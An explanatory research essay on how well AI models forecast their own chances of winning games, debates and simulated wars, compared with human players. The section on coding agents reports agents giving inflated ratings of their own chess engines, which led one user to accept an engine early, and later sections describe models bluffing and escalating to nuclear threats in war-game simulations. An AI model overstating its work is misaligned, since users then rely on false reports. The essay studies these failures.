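| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, longer output allowed | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

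The models other than Flash-Lite were right in 17 of 56 cases, or 30%. Calibrated models would have been right in at least 28. If the cases were independent, the shortfall would be almost three standard deviations, so the overconfidence doesn't come from Flash-Lite alone. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is compatible with good calibration, but eight captures are too few to tell.

Many replies were also unusable. On early turns, 85.6% of Flash-Lite's replies contained both a valid move and valid probabilities, but that share fell to 47.8% in the middle of the game. The scores therefore cover only the turns on which the model followed the format, and those turns may not be typical of the rest.

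### Winning with a false belief

In one game, Flash-Lite put a 70% probability on the opposing Regent being on one square, 20% on another and none on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won immediately, because that piece was the Regent.

The model's beliefs seem to have had little influence on what it captured. Joshi examined 91 captures made on turns when the model had named at least two possible squares for the Regent. The captured piece was on one of the named squares in only 24 of them, about as often as expected by chance. Taking undefended pieces is usually good chess whatever a player believes about the Regent, and it sometimes captures the Regent.

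A list of wins and losses would therefore miss these errors, which are also weak evidence about the accuracy of win forecasts. A player can be wrong about the Regent and still know that it has more pieces and will probably win, or it can locate the Regent correctly but overestimate its chance of reaching it. Researchers have to ask players directly about their chances of winning to measure how accurately they judge them.

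### The missing forecast before a game

The closest test is the study that Carnegie Mellon University described, which included a Pictionary-like game of identifying images. People and chatbots both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but they were forecasting a score and had no opponent to beat. Researchers have not made the central measurement for rated chess, poker and other strategy games, which is to compare the probability of winning that a player states before the game with the result.

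Forecasts would not be hard to collect. Before each game, the model would receive the rules, its side and a description of its opponent, and would state its chances of winning, drawing and losing. The opponents should vary widely in strength. Kolasani and colleagues used an adjustable chess engine rated about 250 at its weakest level and about 125 points higher at each level after that. They rated OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, at 758. An accurate forecast for o3 would therefore be an expected score of 95% against level 1, 51% against level 5 and 3% against level 10. If o3 forecast 70% against all three, it would be failing to distinguish between them and would be too optimistic about levels 5 and 10.

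Testing newer models requires stronger opponents. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), each model played 32 games in total against eight engines of different strengths. That is enough for a rough rating but too few to test forecasts, because the margin of error on a win rate can reach 17 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 385 games.

Existing platforms already run games on this scale. In Game Arena's first chess release, each pair of models played 40 games, which gave each model about 400 games in all. The margin of error can reach 15 points for a model's games against a single opponent, but only about 5 for all of its games. Asking each model for its chances of winning before each game would have let the tournament test forecasts too.

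The newer scheduling system would need some changes to test calibration. Plomecka and colleagues plan fewer games for a pair once they are more than 95% confident which model is stronger. This saved 61.7% of the games, but a calibration test also needs enough games from one-sided pairings, in which the right forecasts are close to 0 or 100%.

Researchers could vary what the prompt reveals about the opponent, from no details to a name, a rating or the results of previous games between the two. This would show whether a model makes a high forecast because it knows little about the opponent or because it fails to use what it knows. A name alone can mislead, because a model that does badly overall may still beat a particular opponent. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' poker results, GPT-5 mini lost more chips than any other model but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

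Some games would also test whether a model can distinguish a game's theoretical result from its own chance of winning. With perfect play, the first player can always win Four in a Row. A model that knows this might forecast a near-certain win when it moves first, but that forecast is reasonable only if it can play almost perfectly. A model could similarly overestimate its chances in chess against an opponent that moves at random. Kolasani and colleagues found that o3 on its medium setting won all 30 games against such an opponent, while GPT-4o drew 90% and won 3.3%.

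Researchers could again check a model's forecasts without measuring its strength by having it play a copy of itself. If each copy plays both sides equally often, its expected score must average 50%. As with debates, researchers could also ask for a forecast from a fresh copy that isn't playing.

Forecasts during the game need a reference that combines the position with the players' strength. A rough starting point is to add the two on the scale of log-odds:

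log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.00368 × *C* + 0.00576 × *D*

Here *p* is the player's expected score, *C* its lead in centipawns and *D* its rating advantage. The first number comes from the Lichess formula and the second from the Elo formula. A player one pawn behind an opponent rated 200 points lower has an expected score of about 69%, whereas the Lichess formula alone gives 41%. Researchers would have to refit both numbers to games between language models. They would also have to reduce the weight on rating as the game nears its end, because the stronger player has fewer moves left to outplay its opponent.

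Asking a model for a forecast might change how it plays, especially if it has to give the forecast and the move in the same reply. Researchers should therefore also run some games without asking for a forecast and compare the win rates.

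## The same questions put to people

Economists have asked human players to make forecasts similar to predicting a win. For *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) surveyed entrants to two Texas hold'em tournaments in California and a chess tournament in Portugal. Before play, the poker players estimated what percentage of the field would be eliminated before them, and the chess players made a similar prediction about their placing.

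A player who expects to outlast 60% of the field is claiming, on average, a 60% chance of finishing ahead of a rival picked at random. A predicted placing doesn't give the player's chance of winning the tournament, which is well under 1% for an average entrant in a field of 155.

An earlier version of the study, Park and Santos-Pinto's *Forecasts of Relative Performance in Tournaments* (2007), sets out the forecasts and errors in detail:

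| | Winter poker, 2004 | Spring poker, 2004 | Chess, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 155 | 167 | 93 |
| Players who replied | 135 | 129 | 60 |
| Forecast a finish at or above the median | 74.1% | 66.7% | 61.6% |
| Average overestimate, in percentiles | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

People therefore also overestimate their chances of success, here by 7 to 10 points. The debating models' opening bets were 14 points too high against a copy of themselves and 23 points too high against a different model, but the contests differ too much for a close comparison.

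About a third of the chess players didn't reply, and stronger players may have been more likely to reply. That difference wouldn't explain the overestimate, because Park and Santos-Pinto compared each forecast with the same player's result. The missing replies would matter more if the players who overestimated their chances were also the most likely to reply.

The survey paid players for accuracy, but its payment rule left room for wishful answers. In the winter tournament, a player received $10 minus the square of the error, measured in percentiles and rounded down before squaring, and nothing if the error was four percentiles or more. Someone who thought the tournament was pure luck would have expected to earn about 52 cents whether they answered 50 or 90.

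A second question partly guards against this. Players could choose a sure payment or one of nine bets on finishing above a given share of the field, and aiming too high cost them more than aiming too low. In the spring tournament, 78.6% still chose bets that paid for a finish above the median. Among the chess players, 63.8% did, and the evidence of bias in their bets was weaker.

### Luck, skill and information

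Luck matters more in poker tournaments than in chess tournaments, and poker players usually know less about their rivals. The poker players' forecasts predicted final placings no better than random guesses. If the players had allowed for this, most would have predicted that they would outlast about 50% of the field. But more than a third of respondents in the winter tournament expected to outlast at least 80%.

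The chess forecasts did contain information about the results. The organisers had posted everyone's Elo ratings at the entrance, which showed players roughly where they stood and seems to have helped their forecasts distinguish high finishers from low ones. The players still overestimated their placing by about as much as the spring poker players did, and Park and Santos-Pinto found that they could have forecast better by using what they knew about the competition.

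Stronger chess players also made smaller errors than weaker ones. The limits of the scale can explain part of such a difference, since a player who finishes last can only err by guessing too high.

Much larger surveys of chess players also show overconfidence. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. The players rated their own ability 89 Elo points above their actual ratings. By the Elo formula, a player who is 89 points stronger than their rating should score about 63% against an opponent with the same rating. If two opponents with the same rating both expected this, their expected scores would add up to about 125% of the available points. However, the players were rating their ability, not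 forecasting a particular game.

Experience doesn't remove overconfidence in other competitions either. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman et al. compared managers' predictions about repeated workplace tournaments with a statistical forecast from their past results. By that standard, 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% underconfident, and the overconfidence was about as common and as large among managers with long experience.

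A study of bridge comes closer to testing forecasts made during play. Each deal begins with an auction, which ends in a contract for one pair to win a certain number of tricks. In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski asked amateur tournament players after the auction how likely the contract was to succeed. The players' estimates were poorly calibrated overall, and paying them for accuracy made no difference.

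In experiments reported in *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions* (Rose and Windschitl, 2008), people overestimated their chances of winning when the task was easy and underestimated them when it was hard. They thought mainly about how the difficulty would affect them and neglected its effect on their opponents. An easy quiz is easy for everyone, so its easiness alone shouldn't raise anyone's chance of winning. Both biases shrank over repeated rounds with feedback.

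Xu and colleagues found that the confidence of the question-answering models they tested varied less with difficulty than people's does. A comparison based on one contest may therefore not generalise, because people and models that are equally optimistic about an easy game might differ considerably on a hard one.

### College debaters and the spread of their forecasts

*A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (Meer and Van Wesep, 2007) is the human study closest to the model debates. It compared US college debaters' predictions with the results of their rounds. The debaters put their chance of winning at about 65% on average, but their forecasts varied more than the models' did. The standard deviation was 35 points, compared with about 8 for the opening bets in debates between different models.

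A spread of 35 points around an average of 65% requires some very high forecasts and some quite low ones. For example, half the debaters might say 100% and the other half 30%. Whether that is better than everyone saying 65% depends on who wins. Suppose the debaters win half their rounds overall:

| Forecasts | Who wins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All say 65% | Half win | 0.27 |
| Half say 100%, half say 30% | 85% of the confident half, 15% of the others | 0.15 |
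| Half say 100%, half say 30% | 50% of each half | 0.40 |

All three groups are 15 percentage points too optimistic on average. The varied forecasts are much better than the uniform ones if the debaters can tell their likely wins from their likely losses, and much worse if they can't. The two would do equally well if the confident half won 35 points more often than the other half.

Some of the college debaters expected to lose, whereas most of the models gave similar, fairly high estimates of their chances whatever the debate, so the human average doesn't show that people and models forecast in the same way. A debater that knows little about its opponent can sensibly give similar estimates for every debate, but only if they are around 50%.

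The college debaters predicted their results more accurately as they gained experience but stayed overconfident, according to Meer and Van Wesep's abstract. This can happen when debaters make fewer large errors in both directions but still slightly overestimate their chances on average.

Human debaters also come to believe in the side they have to argue. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international competitions that assign sides at random. Debaters' beliefs about the facts moved towards their assigned side, and they became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of argument and when the researchers multiplied the reward for accuracy by ten.

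Schwardmann and colleagues measured that confidence by asking debaters how likely teams on the same side were to win in other debates, so that the answer wouldn't depend on the debater's own skill. The same question would be useful for models, because a model that bets heavily on winning a debate could be overrating its assigned case, its own debating, or both.

### Confident players who attack

In some contests, one optimistic player can start a fight that the others don't want. In *Overconfidence in wargames* (Johnson et al., 2006), people ranked themselves against the other players before playing the leaders of countries in a simulated conflict. On average, they expected to do better than the others. Those who made unprovoked attacks had ranked themselves higher than those who didn't.

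This is what the bargaining models predict. But the experiment didn't assign confidence at random, so it can't show that confidence caused the attacks. Men were more overconfident and more likely to attack, and some other difference between the players could have caused both.

### People and chatbots at the same game

The studies so far compare people in one contest with models in another, but *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) gave both the same tasks. The most relevant is a game like Pictionary, in which 164 people and two chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, tried to identify quick sketches by amateur artists. Each chatbot played 30 times.

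Each player first guessed five practice sketches and learned the right answers. They then forecast how many of the next 20 they would get right, guessed all 20 without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right. The averages were:

| | Forecast before | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

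All three groups began overconfident. On average, the people and ChatGPT both overestimated their scores by about 0.7 of a sketch. But people's individual forecasts missed their scores by an average of 2.95 sketches, compared with 1.47 for ChatGPT, because many people were far too hopeful or far too pessimistic. ChatGPT's forecasts before play fell in a narrower range, which made them more accurate here.

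Afterwards, ChatGPT overestimated its score by 3.6 sketches and Gemini by 13.5. Gemini's first forecast was already hard to justify. It expected to identify half of the next 20 sketches, although it would have got all five practice sketches wrong in nearly four games out of five if they were as difficult as the others.

Playing the game gave people a better idea of their own scores, but there is little evidence that it made them less optimistic as a group. The published paper reports that the average size of their errors, whether too high or too low, fell from 2.95 to 2.36 sketches, a statistically significant drop (*p* = 0.003). Their average overestimate fell only from 0.72 to 0.49 of a sketch, and an earlier poster, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, reported that this drop was not statistically significant.

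Despite their final estimates, the chatbots had some idea which of their guesses were right. Players also rated their confidence for each sketch, and the AUROC for these ratings was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, with no significant differences. ChatGPT could separate its good guesses from its bad ones about as well as people could, but it was much worse at estimating its total.

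Thirty games played by one chatbot are also less informative than games played by thirty people, because the same model tends to give similar answers each time. The results are old by the standards of chatbots, since Cash and colleagues ran the game in May and June 2024.

In early 2025 the researchers asked for estimates before and after two trivia quizzes, using somewhat newer models, and the results were more mixed. The first quiz had 22 questions with two possible answers each:

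| | Forecast before | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |

People's estimates of their scores were about right before the quiz and too low afterwards, when they thought they had done worse than if they had tossed a coin. Sonnet underestimated itself both times, and both Claude models' estimates were closer to their real scores after the quiz than before it. Gemini again became more overconfident.

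The second quiz used questions about a university whose name the players didn't know, so they couldn't look up the answers. Haiku's estimates improved again, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. As with the paid programming contracts, only some models revised their estimates of their own performance in the right direction.

Cash and colleagues also asked people and chatbots to predict contests they weren't taking part in. Over ten weeks of American football, people picked the winner in 60.6% of games and expected to be right in 58.7%, so they were slightly underconfident. ChatGPT-3.5 was right 66.4% of the time and expected 67.1%, although it made only nine weeks of predictions. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, was right 56.7% of the time but expected 65.7%, which made it the only one of the three that was clearly overconfident.

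## Coding agents rating their own chess engines, and models in simulated wars

Agents sometimes assess themselves without being asked for a forecast. A coding agent may have to judge whether its program is good enough, and a model in a war game may have to decide whether to settle. These situations are closer to real work than a quiz or a staged debate, but the assessments are harder to interpret because a high rating or a refusal to settle can have causes other than an expectation of success.

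### Ratings from the agents' own tests

For *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write chess engines. Between February and April 2026, the two agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages. The usual opening prompt gave Elo rating as a goal but included no method for measuring it, so the agents arranged their own tests, mostly matches against Stockfish at reduced strength.

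Acher and Jézéquel then measured the engines' strength by having every engine that could play in a tournament face the same five reference opponents, with two minutes per side and an extra second per move. Some engines lost all of these games, so their ratings also depend on games against the other engines.

For 23 engines there is both an agent's rating and an outside one. The agent's rating was too high for 20 of them and too low for three, and the median error was 283 points too high. These nine show the range:

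| Language of the engine | Agent | Agent's rating | Outside rating | Agent's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Codex | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 | +1,078 |
| C | Claude Code | 1997 | 1440 ± 193 | +557 |
| COBOL | Claude Code | 1630 | 1274 ± 85 | +356 |
| Rust, using a chess library | Codex | 2043 | 1723 ± 103 | +320 |
| Java | Claude Code | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 | +116 |
| Rocq, a language for formal proofs | Claude Code | 1500 | 1499 ± 171 | +1 |
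| Rust, a later attempt | Claude Code | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 | −110 |
| Why3, also for formal proofs | Codex | 1008 | 1210 ± 74 | −202 |
| Ruby | Codex | 920 | 1346 ± 72 | −426 |

For 15 of the 34 engines, the agent wrote a script to estimate playing strength. Acher and Jézéquel write that four of these estimates were within 150 points of the outside rating and that the other eleven were 200 to 1,100 points too high. Their tables contradict this, because two of the four accurate ratings belong to engines without such a script, and the ratings for the Why3 and Ruby engines, which had one, were too low.

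If an engine's rating is 200 points too high, the Elo formula gives it an expected score of about 76% against an opponent of equal actual strength. The expected score rises to 84% at the median error of 283 points and to 99.8% at the assembly engine's error.

The errors also varied enough to reverse the order of some engines. According to the agents' ratings, the C engine in the table should score about 66% against the later Rust engine. Acher and Jézéquel's best estimates, which pool all their games, put the C engine at 1415 and the Rust engine at 1990, so the C engine should score under 4%.

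### Optimism or a bad yardstick

Acher and Jézéquel attribute the rating errors to how the agents tested their engines, typically with only 10 to 30 games against each opponent. For an engine that scores half the points, the margin of error is about 215 Elo points after 10 games and about 70 after 100. But playing too few games should make ratings too low about as often as too high, so it can't explain why 20 of 23 errors were in the same direction.

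The choice of opponents explains more. Stockfish has a setting that is supposed to make it play at a chosen rating, and many agents assumed it was accurate. On Acher and Jézéquel's computer, Stockfish played at about 2050 when set to 2400 and at about 2150 when set to 2600. An engine that scored 50% against the 2400 setting would therefore seem about 350 points stronger than it was.

The agents also chose very fast games, often with 50 to 200 milliseconds per move. Acher and Jézéquel say this favours engines with a simple, shallow search, so a good result at that speed may not carry over to longer games.

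Acher and Jézéquel repeated the original tests for 11 engines, playing 953 games, to check whether the agents had invented or exaggerated their results. Nine of the new ratings were within 150 points of what the agent had reported, which suggests that the agents had mostly reported their test results accurately. But the tests themselves were inaccurate. In the seven cases that allow a direct comparison, the repeated tests that relied on Stockfish's rating setting gave ratings averaging 348 points above the outside measurement.

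The repeated test is also evidence against the agents having reported only their luckiest results. If an agent had tested its engine many times and reported the highest rating, the rating would have fallen when the test was repeated. Ten of the 11 agents had reported a single figure, and for seven of them the repeated test gave a higher rating than the agent had reported.

Most of these errors come from inaccurate measurements rather than optimism or pessimism. But an agent can still show optimism by failing to question a flattering result. An agent that has just written a chess engine in assembly language and sees a rating of 2481 might reasonably suspect the test. Researchers could look for this bias by giving some agents opponents whose labels overstate their strength and others opponents whose labels understate it by the same amount. If the agents investigated only the disappointing results,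 that would be evidence of the bias.

One rating resembles a forecast because it came before any measurement. Claude Code planned for its Python engine to reach 1500 to 1800 but never played the matches against Stockfish that would have tested this. The engine's outside rating was 1499, one point below that range. A single case can't show a tendency, but asking every agent for an expected rating before its first test game would separate its expectations from errors in how it measures its engine's strength.

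These ratings also describe a program the agent wrote rather than its own play, so they are more like the reviews that Kaddour and colleagues' agents gave of finished code patches than like a debater's bet. Unlike the patch reviewers, the coding agents had test results, which they trusted too much.

### When to stop improving

An inflated rating can lead a user to stop work too early. In one session, Codex reported a rating of 1670 to 1972 for its C engine, and the user accepted the engine after four prompts, believing it had reached the target. The engine's outside rating was about 1400.

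A bad test also misdirects agents during development, because they use the rating to decide which changes to keep. Acher and Jézéquel found that a real improvement of 20 points could disappear in the noise at Stockfish's highest settings, while a small change in style could look like a gain of 200 points.

As a remedy, they recommend playing at least 100 games at each of several opponent strengths. For the Rocq engine, Claude Code played 100 games each against Stockfish set to 1320, 1500 and 1700, and relied most on the setting where its engine scored closest to 50%. This produced the rating that was only one point off. Some of that accuracy was luck. The same method gave 1640 when Acher and Jézéquel repeated it, and their pooled estimate of the engine's strength is 1315, not 1499.

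Playing more games reduces chance error but doesn't correct a wrong label for an opponent's strength. In the repeated tests, Claude Code's C engine scored 35% against the 2000 setting and 70% against the supposedly stronger 2200 setting, though with about 20 games at each setting, chance may account for part of the reversal. An agent still needs opponents whose strength has been measured independently, preferably ones close to its engine's level. The later Rust engine played 1,200 games in total, but half were against opponents it nearly always beat or nearly always lost to, and these games revealed little about its rating.

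Acher and Jézéquel restarted work on the C engine from the same code, with the same model and a limit of 30 prompts, but gave the agent a better way to test its changes: 14-game matches against opponents of known strength. The engine's pooled rating rose from 1415 to 1798, at a cost of about $30. This was only one engine, and the retry also gave the agent more time to find faults, so the better test may not explain the whole gain.

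Once its test no longer overstated the engine's results, the agent missed the improvement and concluded that the engine's strength was "hovering around baseline". Acher and Jézéquel attribute this to the small number of games. But a gain of that size should have raised the engine's score against the opponent rated 1820 from about 9% to 47%, which several short matches would probably reveal. The engine may have gained less at the faster speed of the agent's own matches.

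### Turning down peace

Models playing war games against each other make threats, boasts and offers to settle, which seem to reveal how confident they are. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 matches on a small grid where each side saw only part of the board. A player could win by destroying the enemy base with tanks, by launching a nuclear bomb when the opponent didn't launch one in the same turn, or by getting the opponent to accept an ultimatum. The models could also offer peace, which ended the match as a draw.

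The models made 14 peace offers. The opponent accepted one, refused 12 and ignored one. The refusals may reflect mutual optimism, but the scoring also gives accurate forecasters a reason to refuse.

A win earned 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0. If a model's chance of winning is *p* and a later draw is unlikely, playing on earns 3*p* points on average. Accepting peace earns 1 point, so the model should refuse whenever *p* is above one third. Two equal players who each correctly forecast a 50% chance of winning would both expect 1.5 points from playing on, so both should refuse.

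Ricci's game differs from the bargaining models of war, in which fighting wastes part of the prize. In the game, peace gives the two players 2 points in total and a win gives 3, so peace is the wasteful outcome. When one side must win, at least one player has a 50% or better chance of winning and should reject peace. This doesn't hold when mutual destruction, which gives both players nothing, is likely, but mutual destruction never happened in the 54 matches.

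The only accepted offer came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which told GLM 5.2 that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a bomb. It actually had 24 and a working launch site, while GLM had 11. GLM replied that it found the threat credible and preferred a draw, which was sensible for a player expecting to lose. DeepSeek's offer is harder to explain as a way of gaining points. It was one unit short of being able to launch and try for all three points, so if anything it settled for too little.

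Ultimatums offer a slightly better test. A player that accepted one lost the match but received half a point, so it should have refused only if its chance of winning was above one sixth. The models accepted three of 59 ultimatums. Ricci doesn't report how often the players that refused went on to win, but anyone could count this from the public replays. If they won far fewer than a sixth of those matches, they probably overestimated their chances. Even then, a player might have refused because it expected another ultimatum that it could accept later.

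Refusals of peace also depend on the instructions. The prompt opened by giving each model the goal of destroying the enemy base, and it described peace as a way to force a draw. A model could therefore refuse peace because it was following instructions. Ricci acknowledges that this wording probably pushed the models towards outright victory. The models were never asked to estimate their chances of winning, which would have made it possible to tell whether they refused because they expected to win or because they were following the prompt.

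### Threats from the losing side

Ricci also reports that 28% of the losing players' messages in the last four turns of nuclear and military matches were bluffs, or threats the sender couldn't carry out. A program counted a message as a threat or boast if it contained a word such as "surrender", "bomb", "strike" or "defeat". Ricci describes no check of whether the sender had the weapons to follow through, so the method doesn't establish that these messages were bluffs.

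The program found such words in 47 of 168 messages from losers and 46 of 168 from winners. Tone was therefore almost useless for telling who was ahead. Many losers also could not have known they were about to lose, because uranium stocks and launches were secret.

Even a real bluff isn't a forecast, because a player that expects to lose has good reason to sound strong if its opponent might then accept peace. The debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment could state their bets privately, but every message in Ricci's game went to the opponent.

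### Forecasting the rival's next move

The private reasoning in Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, is more informative. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model went through three steps before either side saw the other's choice:

- It assessed the situation, its opponent, and its own ability to forecast moves, judge honesty and reason about its own thinking.
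- It predicted the opponent's next action and rated its confidence in that prediction as high, medium or low.
- It announced an intention and then chose an action, which could be different.

Payne did not ask the models for their chance of winning the crisis in any of these steps, but their predictions of the rival's action are still useful because the rules link that action to success. Payne ranked the actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and the side that took the action higher on the scale gained territory. A model that expected a milder action than its rival took was therefore too hopeful about that turn.

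In crises without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Overall, GPT-5.2 expected its rivals to be 43 points milder than they were, so it was the only model that was too hopeful on average by this measure. Claude expected its rivals to be only 6 points more aggressive than they were, while Gemini expected them to be 55 points more aggressive.

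Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of between 135 and 179 points for all three models. This figure averages errors only from turns on which a model underestimated its rival, so it would be positive for any forecaster that ever made such a mistake. It doesn't show whether the models underestimated their rivals more often, or by more, than they overestimated them.

Some hopeful errors had serious consequences. One turn before a deadline, Claude held 3.98 of the 5 points of territory needed for outright victory and wrote that it was "close to total victory". It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude's remark is about as close as these examples come to a win forecast, but we can't tell from it how often such confidence was misplaced, because it gives no numerical probability and comes from a single game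 chosen because it ended in an upset.

Payne says that GPT-5.2 assessed itself accurately, and supports this with quotations in the main results. In one crisis, GPT-5.2 wrote that it could recognise uncertainty but hadn't turned this into better predictions, and it went on making the same kind of mistake. Claude once warned that its analytical approach might make it overconfident, then chose a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. A score would be more convincing than quotations, and researchers could produce one by checking whether models rate their forecasting ability higher in the games where their predictions are closer to the rival's actual moves.

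### Where the escalation comes from

The scale included eight concessions, from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, but none of Payne's models ever chose one. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

League and Dawson (2026) ask where the escalation in such games comes from. Confidence is one possible source, and Payne's rules are another. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, so conceding normally loses ground to the rival. In some scenarios, a leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a character profile describing a high tolerance for risk. A model could escalate in response to all of these cues without expecting to win.

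GPT-5.2 could escalate because it expected to lose. It lost all four of its open-ended crises against other models and usually stayed at low levels of force. In crises with a deadline, its typical peak level of force rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, and it won six of eight. In one of these crises, it escalated after reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". If defeat is otherwise certain, even a reckless attack with a small chance of success can look worthwhile. Because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other details in the scenarios.

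The rules of Payne's simulation also escalated some crises directly. An accident could replace a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action.

But the models mattered too. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat, and their game ended in 16 turns. The rules alone can't explain that difference, though it might come from the models' willingness to take risks or use force rather than from different expectations of winning.

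Asking the models privately for their chance of victory, as part of Payne's first step, would help to distinguish these explanations. All 21 crises produced a winner, so a model's forecasts against its copy should average 50% across the two sides, as in the self-debates, even though the two countries have different forces. Changing the rules so that a negotiated settlement was worth more than a likely defeat would then show whether the models stopped escalating when their forecasts gave them a reason to.

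## Why the forecasts might lean towards success

The evidence on what causes overconfidence comes mostly from question-answering, word association and small games, with very little from win forecasts. A good explanation has to account for why the forecasts are too high, because a model that knew little about its chances could guess too low as often as too high. It also has to apply when a model faces a copy of itself, where the average opening forecast was 64.1% instead of 50%.

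### Training that rewards sounding sure

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores. If the reward model scores answers higher for sounding sure, the chatbot learns to sound sure whether or not it is right.

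In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was bad.

A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. In theory, fully optimised training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to add "confidence 9" or "confidence 3" to an answer, and the reward model scores the first version 3*β* higher. Training then multiplies the odds of the first version by e³, or about 20, so the chatbot chooses it 95% of the time, whether or not the answer is right.

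Leng and colleagues also compared two chatbots before and after preference training. On common-sense questions, the earlier versions used much more of the confidence scale, while the later ones mostly gave scores near the top. The best evidence that the reward model matters comes from retraining it to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school maths problems, a Llama model trained with the corrected reward model was slightly more accurate than one trained in the usual way, and its typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.44 points smaller.

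Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five, including the top model on a leading benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

But a biased reward model doesn't always make a chatbot more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with the same top-ranked reward model, and its stated confidence didn't change. Confidence rose only when they added a penalty for long answers. The penalty also made the model less accurate on open-ended trivia. They conclude that it redirected the training towards sounding confident. But the Llama model had already been through Meta's training, so it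 may have acquired some overconfidence there.

Researchers could test this explanation in a contest by having a model debate itself before and after preference training. If both versions gave equally high forecasts, preference training could not be the main cause. Preference training also can't simply raise every forecast by the same amount, because the debaters' opening bets averaged exactly 50% when the prompt stated those odds.

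### Rewards that count only right answers

Reasoning models also learn from problems with checkable answers. They typically receive a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as an answer the model was sure of. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model this way on multi-step trivia questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the typical gap between its confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.53 to 0.37. On other kinds of question, its accuracy barely changed and the gap widened from 0.40 to 0.46.

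We would expect these figures from a model that says it is 100% confident nearly every time. On the other questions it was right 53.9% of the time, which would leave a gap of 0.46 between its confidence and its accuracy. Before the training, its confidence probably averaged about 93%, so the training made an existing problem worse.

Damani and colleagues then added a Brier penalty to the reward. If *q* is the stated confidence and *p* the true chance of being right, the expected reward becomes:

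*p* − [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model now does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right. The gap fell to 0.03 on the trivia questions and 0.21 on the others, with no real loss of accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that rewards designed to favour overconfidence or underconfidence tend to produce that bias.

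The same reasoning applies to a model trained only to win games, which would get the same reward for a win it thought unlikely as for one it expected. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same games, add the Brier penalty for only one of them, and compare the forecasts the copies make before new games.

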